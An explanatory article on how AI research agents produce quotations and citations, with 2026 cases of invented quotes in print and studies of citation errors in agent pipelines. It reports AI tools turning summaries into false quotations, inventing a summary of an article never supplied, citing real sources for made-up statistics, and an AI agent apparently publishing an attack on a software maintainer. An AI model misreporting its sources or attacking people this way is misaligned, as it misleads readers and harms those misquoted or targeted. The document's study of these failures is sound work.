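# Quotation and attribution norms for AI research and writing agents

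## What quotations and citations promise, and how an AI agent produces them

Attribution is any statement of where words, facts or views come from. Writers attribute by quoting, citing a work, or naming the person who said or wrote something. The customary rules for doing so rest on the assumption that a person has read the source and copied out the words, which no longer holds when a research agent writes the text. A research agent is an AI system that searches for sources, reads them and writes a cited text over many steps without a person directing each one. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all offer such agents. Each agent is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues.

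Text from an AI agent can look thoroughly sourced and still misreport what its sources say. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article that quoted an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, in words he had never said. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that one of the article's authors had used AI tools to help collect quotations and ended up with a paraphrase instead. Readers can't tell a paraphrase in quotation marks from the speaker's actual words.

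### What a writer promises with each form

A direct quotation uses quotation marks to present words as exactly those of a speaker or document. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a libel case about quotations in a magazine profile, the U.S. Supreme Court said that readers take the marks to mean they are reading the speaker's own statement, "not a paraphrase or other indirect interpretation by an author." Quotations get their authority from this, because readers can judge the speaker for themselves instead of relying on the writer's account. The Court allowed for exceptions, such as a television reviewer's plainly hypothetical dialogue, but readers of nonfiction usually have no reason to assume that a quotation is one of them.

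A paraphrase gives a source's meaning in the writer's own words, without quotation marks. The writer may change the wording but not the content, which includes the level of certainty expressed in the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that depart from the documents they should report, describes a small change in certainty. In the source, a study "confirmed" a value, but in the model's version, the study "claims" it. The core claim is the same, but the reader gets a different idea of how good the evidence is.

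A citation points to a work, and ideally to a place in it, so that readers can check a claim. A writer who cites a work promises that readers can find it and that it supports the claim. In what follows, a passage supports a claim if a reader could confirm the whole claim from that passage.

Researchers do not all require evidence to support a whole claim before they count it as fully supported, so the same text could do well under one definition and badly under another. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models back up clinical answers with quotations, and they count a claim as fully supported only if the quotations cover every point in it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a study of errors in research agents, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used looser grading instructions from an earlier benchmark, which award "fully supported" when the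 source backs most of the information in a statement.

The effort needed to check a citation also matters. If a citation points only to a two-hundred-page guideline, the reader has to search for the relevant sentence, and a busy reader may not bother. Zhang and colleagues warn that people often treat the mere presence of a citation as proof.

A byline identifies who is responsible for the text, and one of the two bylined authors at Ars Technica publicly took "full responsibility". A writer who names an expert is claiming that someone of that name exists, holds the stated position, said what is attributed to them, and could confirm or deny it. Shambaugh was able to object to the quotations attributed to him because he is real. Nobody complains on behalf of an invented expert, so that kind of error is harder for outsiders to catch.

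### Five ways attribution fails

Each of these breaks one of the promises above. Where no source appears, the example is hypothetical.

- The cited work does not exist. A report cites a 2021 article in a real heart journal, and the journal never published it. A citation of a work or web address that never existed is a fabricated reference.
- The quoted words are not in the source. A report quotes a guideline as advising "immediate treatment for all patients", and the guideline contains no such phrase.
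- The work does not support the claim. An agent that Hirsch and colleagues examined cited a press release from the accounting firm PwC for a $1 billion investment and for the share of annual fee income it represents; the press release gives the sum and not the share.
- The words belong to another speaker or an earlier source. Some passages in Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* are quotations from other texts, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out, so a writer who credits them to Woolf has every word right and the author wrong.
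- The person does not exist. An article quotes a sleep researcher by name and university, and the university has never employed anyone of that name.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives each citation three separate scores: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. The scores are separate because a citation can pass one test and fail the next. A reader who clicks through and skims will notice a dead link or an off-topic page, but is much more likely to miss a wrong number when the page is about the right subject.

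A quotation can also be exact without supporting the claim it is cited for. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, a program first checks whether the quotation appears word for word in the guideline text, a test known as a verbatim check. A judge model (a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim) then receives only the question, the claim and the quotations. Many accurately copied sentences support only part of the writer's claim. As the Supreme Court observed, an exact quotation can even be misleading in itself if the writer takes it out of context.

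### From search to cited text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is given its context, which is the text available to it, then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It uses this same process to compose an essay and to repeat a sentence from a page in its context, so the repeated sentence is also a prediction, though it may match the original perfectly.

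The software around the model can copy text unchanged from a stored file. Hirsch and colleagues center their analysis on the distinction between extracted snippets and synthesized information. A snippet is a passage that software has copied unchanged from a source and stored with its location. Agents differ in design, but most runs go through some version of six steps, and snippets and synthesized text mix from the start.

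The run begins with the model generating a search query. A search service returns results, which are mostly copied text, though the amount varies a good deal. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the search tool returns only titles and web addresses. AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, receives page content from the top three results, along with an "answer" that the search service has synthesized from them. Only a label distinguishes the copied text from the generated text in that reply.

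Next the agent fetches a page. The download copies the page, but the agent may never receive that copy. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's main model does not see the full text of most pages. Instead, it sends a question about the page to a separate model call, which reads the page and returns an answer that may omit anything the question didn't cover. MS-Agent, another open-source system, passes along very short pages whole, but has a small model summarize longer ones and pick out key excerpts. So an agent can cite a page that was never in its context.

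Notes come next, and the model generates them unless the system also saves snippets. In a case from Hirsch and colleagues, one note cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders and contained a sentence that began "We will keep most of our major holdings", followed by the letter's address. The sentence is in the first person and sounds like Buffett, but a reader can't tell from the note alone whether it is the letter's exact wording or the model's version of it. A model that later reads only the note has no basis for putting quotation marks around the sentence, but nothing stops it from doing so.

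When a run gets too long for the model's context, the system cuts or summarizes earlier material, or a helper agent passes on only its final result. The summaries are generated from text that was itself generated. In the process, quotation marks may disappear, so someone's exact words look like the agent's own. Worse, the marks may stay while the words between them change.

The model also generates the draft, drawing on its training as well as the notes. Hirsch and colleagues found a sentence about Japanese consumers and food safety in which two points came from none of the material the drafting agent had received. The cited page does discuss some of those points, and they take this as a hint that the model already knew the subject. Even when such a point happens to match the cited page, the method is faulty, because the agent was not reporting what it had read. The Buffett sentence also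 reached a finished report, as an ordinary third-person paraphrase that had lost its citation.

Finally, systems may produce citations during drafting or add them afterwards, as Onweller and colleagues note in surveying earlier work. Some use a separate agent for citations; a diagram of Anthropic's Research agent in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* shows separate sub-agents for search and for citation. A web address is generated if the model types it out, but copied if the model picks an entry from a list and software fills in the address. Copying the address does not guarantee that anyone read the page. AI-Q keeps a numbered list of the titles and addresses from its run, and its drafting agent can cite an entry after seeing only the title. Adding citations afterwards also risks citing a page that fits the finished sentence but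 is not the page it came from.

### Why generated words can pass for a quotation

A language model generates quotation marks the same way it generates any other token. Its training data contains many passages in which a name and the word "said" are followed by a pointed first-person remark in quotation marks, and it can complete that pattern with or without a source in its context. Nothing in the generation process links the quoted words to a stored text unless the system's developers add such a link.

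A capable model often copies well when the page is in its context, because each word of the source makes the next one very probable. Errors are most likely where the source has a rare name, a clumsy phrase or a typing error, because a more usual form is also probable there and the model sometimes writes it instead. Telling the model to copy exactly helps, but "an instruction is not a guarantee", as Zhang and colleagues put it.

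When a model quotes without the source text in front of it, it relies on what it retained from training, which can be very close to the original without being identical. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* measures how likely a model is to continue a book passage exactly, and how likely it is to produce a version a few edits away. For one passage about Christopher Robin, the model had almost no chance of producing the exact text but a very good chance of producing a version within two edits of it. Many of the differences the study found in such passages are in punctuation. Others would change a word, and a reader who does not know the book could not tell which kind had occurred.

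Alternatively, software can copy the quoted text. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on its models, splits a plain-text document into sentences. The model outputs a pointer to a sentence, and a program extracts that sentence. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, so the quoted wording matches the document. But the model can still point to a sentence that does not support the claim.

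### How a model writes a reference from memory

References are among the most regular things people write. Surnames come first, then a year, a title, a journal, a volume, page numbers and perhaps a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article). A model trained on a vast number of references has learned this format. It has also learned, roughly, which surnames appear in a field, how the field's titles are usually worded, and which journals publish that kind of work.

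A model cites a famous paper correctly just by predicting likely tokens, because so many other papers cite it in the same form that the true reference is also the most probable sequence. But when a draft needs a source for a narrow claim about, say, sleep and memory in teenagers, the model may have seen the relevant paper only once in training, or never. It still produces a full reference, with a surname common in sleep research, a recent year, a title that closely matches the claim already in its context, and a journal that publishes such work. Each part is plausible given the parts before it, but the model never looks anything up, so nothing tests whether the combination exists.

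The same tendency to produce what is usual also appears in small errors. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) had agents find computer science papers from vague descriptions. Agents that relied on ordinary web search sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad", and sometimes invented page numbers when they could not find the real ones.

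Models seem to invent fake references, not just repeat those they met in training. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested without web search rarely reused parts of the fabrications already in the published literature. They generally came up with different ones, as one would expect if they compose references piece by piece. Two of the models often declined, stating that they could not supply reliable details.

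With a search tool, a model doesn't have to write citations from memory, but if it retypes the record it finds, it is still generating text and can introduce errors. In Szeider's tests, agents that retyped entries from a bibliographic database often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers. In the system he proposes, the model chooses a record and passes its key to software, which fetches the entry and writes it to a file without sending the text through the model.

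## How invented quotations reached print

Between February and May 2026, made-up quotations were found in work published by a technology site, The New York Times and a Danish daily, in a former newspaper executive's newsletter, and in a book about truth. All five writers had used AI tools, and nobody has shown that any of them invented quotations deliberately. Their statements, the publishers' notes and the press coverage show fairly well what most of them wanted from the tool, what it produced, and who eventually checked the quotations against their sources.

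### A paraphrase in the notes

The Ars Technica story was about an AI agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent then apparently published an attack on him by name. On Friday 13 February, the reporter Benj Edwards was adding material from a new post on Shambaugh's blog to a draft from the day before. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces Edwards's statement about what happened next.

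Edwards tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, because of a content policy. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for exact quotations. He was ill with COVID and rushing to finish, and he moved the lines from his outline into the article without checking them against the post.

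Edwards had originally asked for the right thing, but he went wrong after switching to a second tool for a different purpose. Nothing in his notes seems to have marked which lines a program had copied and which a model had written.

Before Edwards had explained himself, Shambaugh pointed out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his blog blocks AI agents, and guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. Techdirt later repeated the block as the reason the first tool failed. But on Edwards's account, the content policy stopped the first tool, and he gave ChatGPT the text by hand. The difference matters because a model that can't open a page has nothing to copy from, but ChatGPT apparently had the whole post in its context and still produced sentences that were not in it. Edwards mentions asking ChatGPT only about the refusal, so it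 is unclear whether ChatGPT misquoted the post on request or gave an ordinary summary that he misread.

Accounts also differ on when the article came down. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) puts the removal two days after publication. According to Ars Technica's retraction notice, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), the article was published at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time on 13 February and removed at 4:22 p.m. the same day. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also reports that it disappeared that Friday. The article was therefore up for an hour and 42 minutes. TheWrap seems to have confused the date of the removal with that of the editor's note, which appeared on 15 February.

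Shambaugh and the site's own readers noticed the problem. Ars Technica had never contacted him, so he first saw the quotations in print. Edwards says that when he realized what had happened, he asked his boss to pull the piece because he was too sick to fix it. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the episode a serious failure, said that a review of recent work had found no other problems, and apologized to Shambaugh. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* objected that the note didn't explain how the quotations had got past every check, or what would change. On 27 February, Ars Technica said its review was over and promised readers a guide to its use of AI. Harrison Dupré confirmed soon afterwards that Ars Technica had fired Edwards.

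### Writing from summaries

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. By early 2026 he was the company's fellow for journalism and society and wrote a newsletter about journalism. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette, that he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini to summarise material, including an interview with the editor of The New York Times and a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) on the future of journalism. He trusted the summaries and wrote from them.

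Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, became suspicious of the newsletter's account of the CJR issue and wrote to the magazine. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an essay by one of the people misquoted, describes what he had found. Vandermeersch had quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists as if their words came from the issue. None of the quotations were in it, and van den Bos couldn't find them anywhere else. The essay's author co-hosts the issue's podcast, but had not said the words attributed to them there. Van den Bos found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts, and NRC, Vandermeersch's old paper, exposed him.

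Vandermeersch said he had already realized in late 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but had not corrected them. Mediahuis suspended him from the fellowship.

On 14 April, an article by Matina Stevis-Gridneff, The New York Times's Canada bureau chief, included one invented quotation from the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre about members of parliament who had switched parties. In the quotation, supposedly from a March speech, he called them "turncoats" and told them to resign that night and fight by-elections the next day. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the passage also ran in print, on page A7.

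A reader appears to have caught the invented quotation. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a repost of an article by Michelle Cyca in The Walrus, says that someone named Iris replied to the reporter's post about the article the day after it came out. The correction followed on 1 May, 17 days after publication. In their note, the editors explained that the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that "AI rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked it. They did not specify what she had asked the tool to do. If she wanted to know Poilievre's position, a summary was a reasonable response, and only the quotation marks made it false on its face.

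The Times replaced the invented remark with a passage from a speech Poilievre gave in April. Although the error had come from a bureau chief, the Times later sent its freelancers what it called a periodic reminder of its AI policy. In *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, Pugliese interpreted the memo as an attempt to prevent a repeat and noted that the Times had said nothing further in public about the incident.

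### A summary of an article the tool never received

In the oddest of the five cases, a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske asked an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article. According to Tobitt, the journalist did not include the article in the request. The tool made up material, and the newspaper published it.

This is the clearest example of a model completing a pattern without a source. A person given the same job would have asked where the article was. A model may also flag a missing article, but this tool evidently did not, and anyone who hadn't read the original could easily have taken its output for a real summary. The journalist could have caught the mistake by opening an article in the newspaper's own archive.

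Berlingske removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Tobitt does not say who spotted the errors. The paper's rules already banned AI for "direct article production" but allowed it for research and summaries where appropriate, so under those rules the journalist had begun with a permitted use. The editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said two rules had been broken: AI may not write the paper's articles, and a journalist must work through whatever a tool returns.

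Ars Technica's rule had a similar gap. It barred the site from publishing unlabeled AI-generated material, and Edwards insisted that humans had written the text of his article. That may well be true of everything except the quotations. A reporter thinking about who writes the article might not notice that such a rule also covers a line in an outline.

### A book that had been through five rounds of editing

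Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of what is true, came out in May 2026 with a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Five days after it went on sale, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, called to ask for the source of a quotation attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The Times published its findings on 19 May. Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* is a syndicated copy of that report, which counts more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the paper had reviewed, among many that were accurate. They had gone wrong in quite different ways:

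- The technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said that" about a passage comparing AI language models to a mirror. She added that ChatGPT had made her sound stuffy, though she put it more rudely.
- Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, said that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it, and that they were wrong as well.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, really had said the words the book gave her, but in a 2023 radio interview. The book cited her *Artificial Unintelligence*.
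- Half of a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre was accurate. He had not said the other half, at least not in those words.

When the Times approached him, Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". He took responsibility and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude while researching, writing and editing the book, as its acknowledgments disclosed. The book's publisher, an imprint of BenBella Books, did not respond to the Times.

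His fuller account came in October, and by then the handful had become 26. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says the manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders challenged citations. The AI errors they caught were web addresses that led nowhere, false DOIs, and quotations with no source. They missed the ones that read cleanly. That part of the account is believable, because a smooth sentence attributed to a well-known person gives an editor no reason to question it.

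Rosenbaum's explanation of where the bad quotations came from is harder to assess. He says that the AI "fixed" some quotes during editing to improve them. This can happen. He used AI to refine language, and a model asked to polish a page generates the whole page again, including the words between quotation marks, unless something protects them. That would explain McIntyre's half-real quotation well. It could also explain Swisher's, since the new edition quotes her correctly, though nothing she told the Times suggests that the false version was based on a genuine remark. It doesn't explain Broussard's, whose words stayed the same while their source changed. Editing would have had to change Barrett's lines drastically, since she rejects the ideas in them. More likely, the 26 errors arose in several ways, some of them during research.

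The October article also has a new attribution problem. Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The credit accurately shows where the words came from, but a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company that makes it.

### How far a machine summary explains the cases

Machine summaries may explain all of these cases. A writer reads the summary instead of the source, forgets or never knew that the wording is not the source's, and puts it in quotation marks. Vandermeersch's account fits this explanation exactly, and so do the limited details in the Times's note on Poilievre.

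The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026) describes a September 2026 case from outside publishing. Stephen Aaron, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, submitted an appeal in a murder case that contained invented police testimony. He told the court that he had used ChatGPT to summarise trial proceedings, and the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt.

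The Ars Technica case fits only in part. A paraphrase ended up in Edwards's notes, but he had wanted exact words and, by his account, never asked for a summary. The Berlingske journalist wanted a summary, but there was no source behind the one he got. Rosenbaum's book fits worst. He used AI to summarise documents, so some of the 26 may have started that way, but he blames the editing, and a summary that rewords its source can't explain Broussard's quotation, in which every word was right.

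In each case, words that had passed through a language model went into print inside quotation marks without anyone first finding them in the source. The effort needed to check varied a good deal. Shambaugh's post was a couple of pages long, as Aftermath pointed out with some scorn. Checking Poilievre's supposed remark would have required a recording or transcript of a speech, and checking Barrett's would have meant searching a whole book. The DARPA researcher was unnamed, so there was no one to ask, and the only defence would have been to leave the quotation out.

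Edwards mistook generated words for copied ones, but writers can also mistake copied words for text they can use as their own. In January 2026 the Times published a freelancer's book review containing language from an earlier review in The Guardian. The reviewer, Alex Preston, said that an AI tool had put it into his draft and that he had failed to spot it. In both cases, the tool's output didn't show whether the words were copied or generated.

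Fintan O'Toole went further in the Irish Times, arguing, in CJR's summary, that there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this type of journalism. The five cases don't quite establish that. In most of them, opening the named source would have exposed the invented quotation, and a writer can still use a summary to find lines worth quoting, then check those few lines in the original. But O'Toole has a point about the incentive, because people use summaries to avoid reading the original. Vandermeersch had spent his career in newspapers and had already found AI-generated quotations in two of his own articles, yet he did not go back and check the rest.

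### Were the words really paraphrases?

In partial defence, Vandermeersch said he had wrongly put words into people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases". Edwards's statement makes the same point, and so in effect does the Times's note, which describes a summary that became a quotation. If that is right, the writers reported what people think and wrongly put it in quotation marks, which is careless but much better than making things up.

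The CJR essay answers that the words "could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist". The author searched for any occasion on which they might have said something about "immersive knowledge", the subject of the invented remark, and found none. Google's AI Overviews pointed to someone else's speech, which quoted the author on another topic.

Both sides can be right about different quotations. One way to test the defence is to remove the quotation marks and check whether the remaining sentence is a fair report.

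The invented McIntyre quotation roughly matches his views. He told the Times that the ideas were in line with his work and that one might say such a thing about it "without the quotation marks", although the phrase "societal value" looked wrong to him. Shambaugh's probably matches his views too. The article quoted him as warning that AI agents can "generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". In the post where he disowned the quotations, he wrote of "targeted harassment, personal information gathering, and blackmail at scale". He complained that he had never written the quoted sentences, but he did not dispute the opinion. The invented version is noticeably milder than what he wrote, which matters even when the gist is right, because readers use a quotation to judge how strongly a speaker feels.

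It is doubtful that the remark invented for Poilievre reflects his position. In the April speech that the Times now quotes, he said that constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who changes parties. The invented remark has him demanding that such members resign at once. A recall procedure and an immediate by-election are different proposals, so a reader who took the false quotation as a paraphrase of the speech would misunderstand what he proposed. He may have called for by-elections elsewhere. The editors' note, as Willison (2026) quotes it, says only that he did not use the word "turncoats" for party-switchers "in that speech". Tobitt's version omits that limit and says that he had not used the word.

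The quotation attributed to Barrett would misstate her science even as a paraphrase. The book had her say that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", but she told the Times that in her view emotions are not reactions at all and that she tends to avoid the word "truth". The quotation attributed to the CJR author would also be wrong as a paraphrase, according to that author. Berlingske's removed section could not have been an accurate paraphrase either, because the tool had no article to paraphrase.

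The defence has a further problem, even for the quotations that pass. A writer who has read only the summary can't say whether it is a fair paraphrase, and Vandermeersch trusted the summaries to be accurate. If he had removed every quotation mark before publishing, he would still have been making claims about eight people's views on the same poor evidence. The errors would also have been harder to find, because van den Bos would have had no exact words to search for and could hardly have searched for the absence of an opinion.

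The defence carries some weight on the question of intent. A writer who trusts a false summary has also been misled, and nobody has produced evidence that Vandermeersch knew the CJR quotations were false when he published them. He also didn't rely entirely on this defence, and called what he had done wrong, not merely careless. But he said that some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of people's words. Presenting an interpretation as a quotation is a different fault from trusting a bad summary, and a writer can do it without a chatbot.

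### Why the list gives no rate

Lists like Tobitt's don't show how often AI-assisted writing contains an invented quotation. Press Gazette describes its list as a round-up of the main examples and asks readers to send in any it has missed. Nobody knows how many articles were written the same way without incident, or how many contain false quotations that no one has checked.

Such a list also includes only the invented quotations that someone noticed, which is most likely when the person quoted is alive, well known and likely to see the piece. In the four cases where the discoverer is known, people outside the publication pointed out the problem: Shambaugh and readers, a freelancer, a reader on Bluesky, and a reporter at another organization. A made-up remark attributed to an obscure official in a long report could go unnoticed for years.

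Closer checking also turns up more bad quotations. The Times found more than half a dozen in the parts of Rosenbaum's book it reviewed, and the later total was 26. The CJR essay, written in March, mentions another new book, by the British commentator Matt Goodwin, that appeared to contain nonexistent quotations, along with some web addresses that still had "ChatGPT" in them.

So a few months without new invented quotations on the list is weak evidence of improvement. In the September 2026 update of Tobitt's list, the most recent entries about words falsely attributed to real people dated from May. Later entries concern other things, such as opinion pieces written with AI, chatbot replies left in published text, and fake experts and bylines. Newsrooms may have become more careful about quotations over the summer, or fewer people may have been checking.

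Two of the cases include a total, but neither gives a usable rate. Van den Bos's 15 out of 53 is a share of posts, not quotations, and covers only one writer, whom he checked because he already suspected something. Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations, but many have no quotation, so dividing 26 by 400 would have no clear meaning. To measure an actual rate, someone would have to choose the texts before knowing which ones were bad, then look up every quotation in them.

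## Keeping the chain from a claim to its first source

Hirsch and colleagues studied citations, though not quotations, by sampling sentences from inside three open-source research agents and checking each one against the material the agent had at that point. Their results concern the source chain, the recorded path from a claim in the finished text back to the document or speech where it first appeared. An agent can break that chain between its notes and its draft. It can also start from a page that only repeated another page, which makes the chain longer than the citation suggests.

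### Where the chain breaks inside an agent

In May 2026, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit held the top three open-source places on DeepResearch Bench, a set of test questions for research agents. Each system has a searcher that fetches and condenses pages, a researcher that writes notes with citations, using what the searcher returns, and an orchestrator that directs the run and assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

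Checking a finished sentence against the pages it cites can show that something went wrong, but not at which step. So Hirsch and colleagues compare what each component wrote only with the input it received, which they assume was accurate and properly cited. If a searcher makes something up and the researcher repeats it faithfully, they count the error only against the searcher.

A judge model checks each sentence separately. It first collects every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If those passages don't support the whole sentence, the verdict is hallucination. The judge then sets aside any passage that arrived without a citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the verdict is "uncited input reliance", meaning that the component used something it could not trace. Next, the judge checks the sentence's own citations. If it has none, although its input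 did, the verdict is "uncited output". If its citations don't support the whole sentence, the verdict is "insufficient citations". For snippets, the judge simply checks whether the source document supports the whole snippet. This check is needed because cutting a passage out can remove a condition or a name that it depends on.

On 20 questions, with up to ten samples per component for each question, the shares with an error were:

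| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, generated summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

A snippet is a copy, so about the only thing that can go wrong is lost context, while a note can fail in four ways. This gives snippets a built-in advantage here, but it is also the argument for keeping them.

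The gap between AI-Q's summaries and MS-Agent's is harder to interpret because the systems differ in both method and model. AI-Q's summaries merge several pages, while MS-Agent's cover one page each. Merging probably does cause errors, since a model can easily give one page's number to another page's subject. But the model clearly matters too. TrajectoryKit also summarizes single pages, using a small open model, and makes many times more errors than MS-Agent. AI-Q's researcher runs on a much smaller model than its orchestrator, so a stronger one might well lower the 70.8%. Hirsch and colleagues leave testing the same model in every role to future work.

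They also traced errors in the finished reports by starting from a badly cited sentence and working backward through the components until one failed the test. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and the researcher 14.8%. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the reporter introduced about equal shares, and in TrajectoryKit the orchestrator introduced all of the errors.

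The AI-Q result seems inconsistent with the table, where the researcher is wrong more than twice as often as the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the method stops at the first component that fails. If the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandle the same claim, the error counts only against the orchestrator, so the 84.7% does not mean that the researcher's notes are harmless.

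About 30% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the claim was in the notes, but the orchestrator lost or muddled its citation, or the claim never had one. These errors lower citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the identifiers of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator tended to cite real sources for precise statistics it had invented.

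One error chain from AI-Q shows how an invented claim can come to look credible as it passes through a system. AI-Q was researching the U.S. Space Force's new office for operations between the Earth and the Moon. The search service's generated answer included commitments to share tracking data with NASA and others, which appeared in none of the pages it had retrieved. The researcher restated part of this and attached the URLs of two real articles. The orchestrator softened the claim to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA is space situational awareness) and cited three articles. By then the claim was modest and plausible, and the only way to catch the error was to read the articles.

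Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes separately on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages those notes cited. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction. Citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their claims, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. The overall report quality score hardly changed.

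They call the gain in recall substantial, which seems generous. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could account for much of a five-point rise. The gain in precision from snippets is somewhat firmer. With either fix, about three in ten claims that needed a citation still lacked adequate support.

The judge model also makes mistakes. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdict matched the human annotators' final label 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the judge and the final label and 0.71 between the annotators. That is good enough to tell a component that is usually right from one that is usually wrong, but small differences remain in doubt. The annotators judged only generated text, so nobody has checked the snippet figures in the same way.

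### How much of the page the writing model sees

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how long the snippets given to a writing model should be, using a model small enough to run on a laptop. In each of 63 tasks, the agent had to write a cited brief on the question of a recent research paper, and the works cited in that paper served as the "gold" sources. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model saw, from the first 400 characters (about 60 words) to the first 1,500.

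The share of cited claims supported by their source rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with sources the agent had found by searching, and from 0.37 to 0.58 with the gold sources. Most of the gain came from the first step, from 400 to 800 characters. Values from a second judge model differed somewhat but showed the same rise.

More text did little to help the agent cite the right works. Its search found only 43% of the gold sources, and it already cited more than 90% of those, so most of the loss happened before the model began to write. Repairing the brief afterwards didn't recover the missing sources. When the software dropped claims that failed a check, the share of claims that were supported rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but the share of gold sources cited fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Chaganti counts this as roughly no progress because the product of the two shares barely changed. It may still be a good trade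 for attribution, since a shorter brief with fewer false citations does less harm than a fuller one with more.

The experiment used one small model and always showed the start of the document. Longer excerpts therefore also reached past the abstract, so Chaganti can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of different text. However, WebCiteS, an earlier study that Chaganti cites, found that citations got worse when models received full pages instead of selected snippets. These results suggest that the two-line blurb under a search result is too little to write from, and that a stored snippet should include the sentences around the relevant one.

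### Claims that gain authority by repetition

An agent can handle its notes perfectly and still repeat a claim that nobody ever established, as scholars did long before language models existed.

In 1974 Vernon Ahmadjian, a leading expert on lichens, told a seminar that they dominate 8% of the Earth's land surface. None of the students asked where the number came from. One of them, Douglas Larson, repeated it at a conference in 1986 and in the printed proceedings the next year, without mentioning Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian used the number in a letter to the journal *BioScience* and credited it to Larson, evidently not realizing that it was his own. Larson and two coauthors later traced it from there into 76 academic papers and 37 items in popular media (Drotos, Larson and McMullin 2024, *Scientific telephone*), although nobody has measured how much land lichens cover.

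The claim also changed as it spread. At least 12 of the papers stated it as a certainty, 17 changed the number to anything from 6% to 10%, and at least 18 replaced "dominated" with another idea, such as cover or diversity. An agent that searched for the figure today would find dozens of papers that roughly agree, some citing Ahmadjian and some Larson. It could reasonably take this for independent confirmation, even though all of the papers go back to one remark in a seminar room.

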